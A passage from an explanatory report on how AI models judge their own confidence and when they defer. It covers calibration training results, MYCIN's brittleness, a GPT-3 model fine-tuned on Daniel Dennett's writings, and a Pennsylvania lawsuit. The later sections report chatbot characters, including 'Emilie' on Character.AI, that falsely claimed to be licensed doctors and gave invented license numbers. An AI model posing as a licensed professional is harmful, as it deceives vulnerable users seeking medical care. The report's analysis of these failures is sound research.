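Both penalties improved calibration but reduced accuracy. Across the two models and tasks, RLCR was 4 to 9 points less accurate than training that rewarded only right answers. CaOPD avoided this drop and usually had the lowest ECE, although RLCR did slightly better for Olmo 3 on chemistry (0.229 against 0.241). Part of CaOPD's advantage in accuracy comes from SDPO, which had already outperformed reinforcement learning on chemistry. Zhang and colleagues ran the competing methods themselves and had to adapt CAR to their setup, so its developers might get better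 results from it.

CaOPD's calibration carried over only partly to new tasks. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen3 on tool use with CaOPD added to SDFT and tested it on chemistry. Its expected calibration error was 0.358, against 0.599 with SDFT alone, but it was no better at ranking right answers above wrong ones (34.8 against 35.3 percent). When the model was trained on chemistry and tested on tool use, its average confidence was 95 percent and its accuracy 65 percent, almost the same as before any training. These results suggest that much of what the model learned was specific to the training task, although Zhang and colleagues describe it as a general skill of judging its own uncertainty.

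When a model learned one task and then the other, CaOPD preserved useful confidence better than SDFT alone. After learning chemistry and then tool use with SDFT alone, Qwen3 never gave a right tool-use answer higher confidence than a wrong one. With CaOPD, it did so 51 percent of the time.

None of these experiments let the models decline to answer. Zhang and colleagues suggest that a small model could answer when its confidence is high and pass other questions to a larger model, but they haven't tested this. Results from their smallest model, with 0.6 billion parameters, suggest that the confidence threshold would need to be set carefully. After SDFT, the model stated full confidence in its answers, so it would never have passed a question on. After CaOPD, its average confidence was about 30 percent, although it got about 58 percent of its answers right, so it would probably have passed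 on many questions that it could have answered correctly.

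## Programs and chatbots that speak for human experts

There are three common ways to make a program speak for a human professional. Its builders can interview the professional and write down their knowledge as rules. They can train a model on the professional's own writings or decisions, which is called behavior cloning. Or they can tell a general-purpose model to play a doctor or a lawyer, without using the work of any particular one. A professional who gets a question outside their field will usually refer the person asking to someone else, but none of these methods guarantees that the program will do so.

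### How an expert system reached a conclusion

The expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s relied on rules taken from specialists. One of the best known was MYCIN, a Stanford program that advised doctors on treating meningitis and bacterial infections of the blood. MYCIN had about 450 rules and 1,000 additional facts, according to *Major Lessons from This Work*, the closing chapter of a book by its builders. Each rule linked certain findings to a conclusion they supported. Specialists supplied the medical knowledge, and programmers called knowledge engineers turned it into rules. The specialists then reviewed how MYCIN handled particular cases and suggested corrections.

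This was not behavior cloning, because no program learned from a record of the specialists' decisions. The builders considered having a program work out new rules from examples but didn't have the resources to try it.

MYCIN reasoned backward from a goal:

1. It started with a question, such as which organism was causing the infection, and found the rules whose conclusions bore on it.
2. It compared each rule's conditions with what it already knew about the patient.
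3. If it was missing a fact, finding that fact became a new goal. MYCIN looked for rules that could establish it, and asked the doctor if there were none.
4. It weighed the evidence for each organism and recommended drugs against the likeliest and most dangerous ones.

A consultation usually took 50 or 60 questions. Every rule also had a certainty factor, which came from asking specialists how much more strongly they would believe the conclusion once they knew the conditions held. For evidence in favor of a diagnosis, the factor is roughly

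(P(d | e) − P(d)) / (1 − P(d)),

where d is the diagnosis and e is the evidence. If a finding raises the chance of a streptococcal infection from 20 to 60 percent, it covers half of the distance to certainty, so its factor is 0.5. Two supporting rules with factors a and b combine to give a + b(1 − a). Two weak rules with factors of 0.1 therefore give 0.19, which was just short of the 0.2 that MYCIN required before it would consider an organism further.

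MYCIN could therefore hold back a conclusion when the evidence was weak. But its certainty factors measured the evidence for organisms on a fixed list of 120, which had no entry for a problem that wasn't an infection.

### Why no rule recognized the wrong kind of case

MYCIN's rules could test only facts that the program had terms for. In *Some Expert Systems Need Common Sense*, McCarthy (1984) noted that MYCIN returned "unrecognized response" if a user entered a newly discovered bacterium. This apparent deferral depended only on whether the name was on MYCIN's list, not on whether MYCIN could handle the patient.

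A case described entirely in familiar terms passed this check. McCarthy gave the example of a patient with cholera bacteria in the intestines. MYCIN recommended two weeks of the antibiotic tetracycline and nothing else. The drug would presumably kill the bacteria, but the patient would probably die long before the two weeks ended. A doctor would know that the diarrhea also needs treatment.

McCarthy noted that MYCIN's variables could stand for bacteria, symptoms, tests, sites of infection, antibiotics and treatments, but not for doctors, hospitals, illness or death. MYCIN therefore could not represent that a patient might die during treatment, or that a different doctor should take over. Even if a specialist had explained when to refer a patient, the knowledge engineers would have had to extend the program before they could write the rule.

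McCarthy also told MYCIN that a sample from a male patient had come from amniotic fluid, which surrounds a fetus, and the program accepted it. MYCIN had a rule that male patients aren't pregnant, which spared doctors pointless questions, but it evidently didn't check the source of the sample against that rule. The builders acknowledged that some medically impossible entries got through, and that the program assumed a cooperative and knowledgeable user.

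The form of the rules made such mistakes harder to catch. According to the builders, a rule that leads directly from A to B may stand for a longer chain, from A to A₁ to A₂ to B. The rule leaves out the middle steps because they don't matter in everyday practice. A specialist who knows them can notice when one doesn't hold, but the rule applies whenever A is true. Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik (1986), in *Expert Systems*, observed that MYCIN had no model of how diseases cause symptoms or how treatments cure them. They added that such systems often contain specialized knowledge without any statement of its limits.

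These weaknesses did not show up in MYCIN's main evaluation. Outside specialists judged its advice on randomly selected hard cases, alongside advice from Stanford's doctors and students. They disagreed with MYCIN no more often than with Stanford's infectious-disease faculty. But the cases came from MYCIN's subject, so the evaluation did not test how it would handle a patient who belonged in another department.

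Experts in the field gave McCarthy different opinions on whether MYCIN was fit to sell to doctors. Some thought it would be acceptable if someone kept its medical knowledge up to date. Others considered it far from usable because it couldn't detect when a case was beyond its limits. McCarthy had some sympathy for the first view, since a doctor can read the documentation and decide when to use the program. This leaves the decision to defer with the doctor. Similarly, other doctors in a hospital decide which patients an infectious-disease specialist sees, so the specialists who supplied MYCIN's knowledge may have had little reason to mention patients who should never have been sent to them.

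Builders could design an expert system to hand decisions back to people. Bobrow and colleagues describe Pride, a Xerox program that helped engineers design the mechanisms that move paper through copiers. It checked each design against constraints, such as how wide one roller had to be compared with another. When a design broke a constraint and the program's stored advice couldn't fix it, Pride prompted the engineer for guidance. This was possible because Pride could test its own work, as the reasoning models in an earlier section could test their solutions to mathematics problems. But a check on roller widths can't detect that the engineer is working on something other than a copier.

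### The car with measles

*On the Thresholds of Knowledge* (Lenat and Feigenbaum, 1987) compares expert systems to travelers on a high plateau. Their competence is high until they reach the edge of their knowledge, and then it drops sharply. The paper's example is a program for diagnosing skin diseases that might decide a ten-year-old car with reddish spots on its body had measles. People have the same difficulty, but their plateau is much broader and the drop is gentler.

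Lenat and Feigenbaum's example is hypothetical. They wrote that a program "might" make the mistake, but didn't name a program or describe a test. McCarthy's cholera patient is better evidence because it concerns a real program.

The illustration still shows how the failure would work. Suppose the program has a rule that leads from reddish spots to measles. A dermatologist knows that, in between, a virus infects a person and the skin becomes inflamed. The car can't be infected, but the program never checks for that. The car has an age, a body and reddish spots, so a user can answer all of the program's questions about it.

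A rule against diagnosing cars would solve only this case, since someone could then describe a boat or a doll. Lenat, Prakash and Shepherd (1985), in *CYC*, defined brittleness as failure on problems that the builders did not foresee, so the builders can't remove it by listing exceptions. Lenat and Feigenbaum proposed giving programs a very large stock of general knowledge, including facts as basic as "living things get diseases". They compared this to an engineer repairing an unfamiliar circuit, who can fall back on general electronics, then on experience with similar products, and finally on switching the device off and on or shaking it. They admitted that they had less evidence for this proposal than for the value of specialized knowledge.

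General knowledge would help a program reject the car, but it wouldn't necessarily teach the program to defer. The engineer in the example keeps trying weaker and weaker methods instead of calling a colleague. A program that does the same will give a plausible answer where a narrower program would give an absurd one, so the user may find it harder to notice that the program is working outside its field.

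Large language models have learned much of this general knowledge from text, so they are unlikely to diagnose measles in a car. A language model that speaks for an expert is more likely to produce something the expert could have said but didn't.

### A model of Daniel Dennett

Schwitzgebel, Schwitzgebel and Strasser (2023), in *Creating a Large Language Model of a Philosopher*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on 15 books and 269 articles by the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who wrote mainly about consciousness, free will and evolution. This is behavior cloning, because the model learned to reproduce Dennett's output, but it doesn't exactly match the earlier definition. The training text was mostly published prose, so the model learned how Dennett continued a passage more than how he answered other people's questions.

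The researchers put ten philosophical questions to Dennett and to the model. They collected four answers from the model to each question without picking the best ones, though they discarded answers that failed certain fixed criteria. Participants then saw Dennett's answer alongside the model's four and tried to identify it.

The 25 experts on Dennett's work chose correctly 51 percent of the time. Guessing would give 20 percent, and the researchers had expected 80. The experts' score is what one would get by recognizing Dennett's answer 39 percent of the time and guessing the rest:

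0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51.

On two of the ten questions, the experts chose one of the model's answers more often than Dennett's. A group of 302 philosophy blog readers did about as well as the experts. Another 98 people without this background did little better than chance at picking out the human philosopher's answer.

An expert who picked one of the model's answers instead of Dennett's was not necessarily misled about his views, since Dennett might have agreed with that answer. But Schwitzgebel and colleagues recognized that the model also produced answers he would not have given. Dennett told the news site Motherboard in 2022 that most of the model's answers were pretty good, but that a few were nonsense or got his views plainly wrong. The experts' results suggest that readers can't rely on style to tell the accurate answers from the inaccurate ones. Gudibande and colleagues found the same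 problem in models trained to imitate ChatGPT.

The experiment did not test whether the model had learned when Dennett would defer. All ten questions concerned subjects he had written about. The researchers also dropped any answer more than five words shorter than Dennett's. This kept length from revealing which answers were the model's, but it also meant that a brief "I don't know" could not have appeared among the choices.

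There are reasons to expect that the model would rarely defer. Authors seldom publish on subjects they know nothing about, so Dennett's books rarely show him declining to answer, just as a public forum doesn't show the readers who don't reply. If someone had asked him how to treat kidney stones, he would presumably have suggested seeing a doctor, but his philosophical works would contain few exchanges like that. The blind guess that Kang and colleagues described would probably also be a confident answer, because nearly all of Dennett's pages are confident argument.

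The Dennett model also differs from most of the students in earlier sections because its training covered many things its expert did not know. Before the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3, it had been trained on a huge collection of text, including some about kidney stones. It might therefore answer a question about them correctly in Dennett's voice. The answer could be useful medical information, but it would be an invented account of what Dennett thought.

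A model that speaks for a particular person therefore has limits both on which questions it can answer correctly and on which it can represent the person. A model of Dennett may be able to answer a question about kidney stones correctly but not represent him on it. It also can't represent him on an opinion he never published, even if the question concerns philosophy. The abstention training described earlier uses correct answers to find the first limit, but researchers would need to ask the person to find the second.

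Dennett died in 2024, but researchers could run such a test with a living author. They would fine-tune a model on the author's writings, then ask the author and the model questions inside and outside the author's field, keeping short answers and refusals. They would also ask the original model the same questions, after only instructing it to play the author. If the fine-tuned model deferred on the same questions as the author, and the instructed model didn't, that would be evidence that the writings had taught the fine-tuned model something about the author's limits. If neither model deferred, fine-tuning had probably taught it mainly the author's voice and opinions.

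### "Emilie", doctor of psychiatry

Most chatbots that present themselves as professionals have not learned from any particular professional. On the website Character.AI, people talk to characters that other users created, all of which run on the company's language model. On May 1, 2026, Pennsylvania sued the company for practicing medicine without a license. The Pennsylvania Department of State's *Petition for Review in the Nature of a Complaint in Equity* (2026) describes a conversation between a state investigator and a character called Emilie. These are the state's allegations, not findings by a court.

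The investigator searched the site for "psychiatry" and chose a character named Emilie from many results. The character's description read "Doctor of psychiatry. You are her patient." Users had interacted with the character about 45,500 times by mid-April. The investigator told Emilie that he felt sad, empty, unmotivated and tired all the time. The character mentioned depression and asked whether he wanted to book an assessment.

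He then asked whether Emilie could do the assessment, to see if medication might help. "Well technically, I could," the character replied. "It's within my remit as a Doctor." It claimed to have studied at Imperial College London, to have practiced for seven years and to be registered in the UK. When he asked about Pennsylvania, it claimed to be licensed there too and gave a license number that the state says is not valid.

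The symptoms were within a psychiatrist's field, so a psychiatrist licensed in Pennsylvania could have assessed him, while one licensed only in the UK would normally have referred him to a local colleague. Constant tiredness can also have physical causes, such as anemia or an underactive thyroid, so a psychiatrist might have ordered blood tests or involved his family doctor. The character offered to book an assessment, which resembled the proper next step, but then presented itself as the doctor who could carry it out.

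Nothing in the complaint suggests that Emilie learned from a psychiatrist's notes, conversations or writings. According to the complaint, the underlying model learned from books, articles, code and social media posts. The complaint also says users can "train" characters to have a personality, but this means customizing a character, not supervised learning from an expert's work. Emilie is therefore a case of role-play rather than behavior cloning from a psychiatrist, so it can't show that a clone of a real psychiatrist would make the same claims.

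The argument from the first section may still help explain the false license number. Doctors usually say yes when a patient asks whether they have a license, because people without a license aren't doctors. A model that continues the conversation as a doctor would is therefore likely to say yes too. License numbers are arbitrary, like the birthdays in Kalai and colleagues' proof, so a model without one can only make up a number.

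The role may also have kept the model from stating that it is a computer program, which it might readily do if asked without the character's description. Investigators could check by asking the same questions with and without the description. If the model claims a license only when playing the character, it has the information it needs to defer, and the instruction to play a doctor keeps it from using that information. More training on the model's own record of right and wrong answers would then do little good, but a better instruction might help, as it did in *AbstentionBench*.

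### Other sites and state bans

White (2026) reported in *As Pennsylvania cracks down on AI, multiple chatbots continue to pose as doctors* that, like Emilie, characters on five other sites (Talkie, Janitor, Kindroid, Replika and Nomi.AI) claimed to have Pennsylvania medical licenses and gave false numbers. A reporter for the news organization Spotlight PA chose an existing character or, where necessary, typed a description to create a doctor, then listed invented symptoms and asked for a diagnosis.

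The typed descriptions show especially clearly that a character doesn't need an expert's data to claim an expert's qualifications. Both the reporter and the state investigator asked about licenses directly, so their conversations show that these characters would keep up the pretense under questioning, but they don't show how often the characters claim a license without being asked.

Pennsylvania's Medical Practice Act prohibits anyone without a license from practicing medicine or offering to. The state can ask a court to stop them without showing that they harmed anyone, so its case also doesn't depend on whether Emilie gave bad advice. For a human doctor, the law treats the license as evidence of competence, and the doctor is expected to refer patients whose problems are beyond that competence. A chatbot character can claim to have a license without having the competence or the habit of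 referring patients.

By November 2026, Colorado, Illinois, Maine, Nevada, Rhode Island, Tennessee and Vermont had gone further and banned AI therapy chatbots, according to *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots* (Ruder, 2026). In this report's terms, a complete ban sets the deferral rate for therapy at 100 percent. It doesn't require a chatbot to recognize which patients it can't help, but it also rules out help that the chatbot could have given safely. Someone still has to decide what counts as therapy, for instance when a person tells a general-purpose chatbot about a bad week at work and asks what to do.
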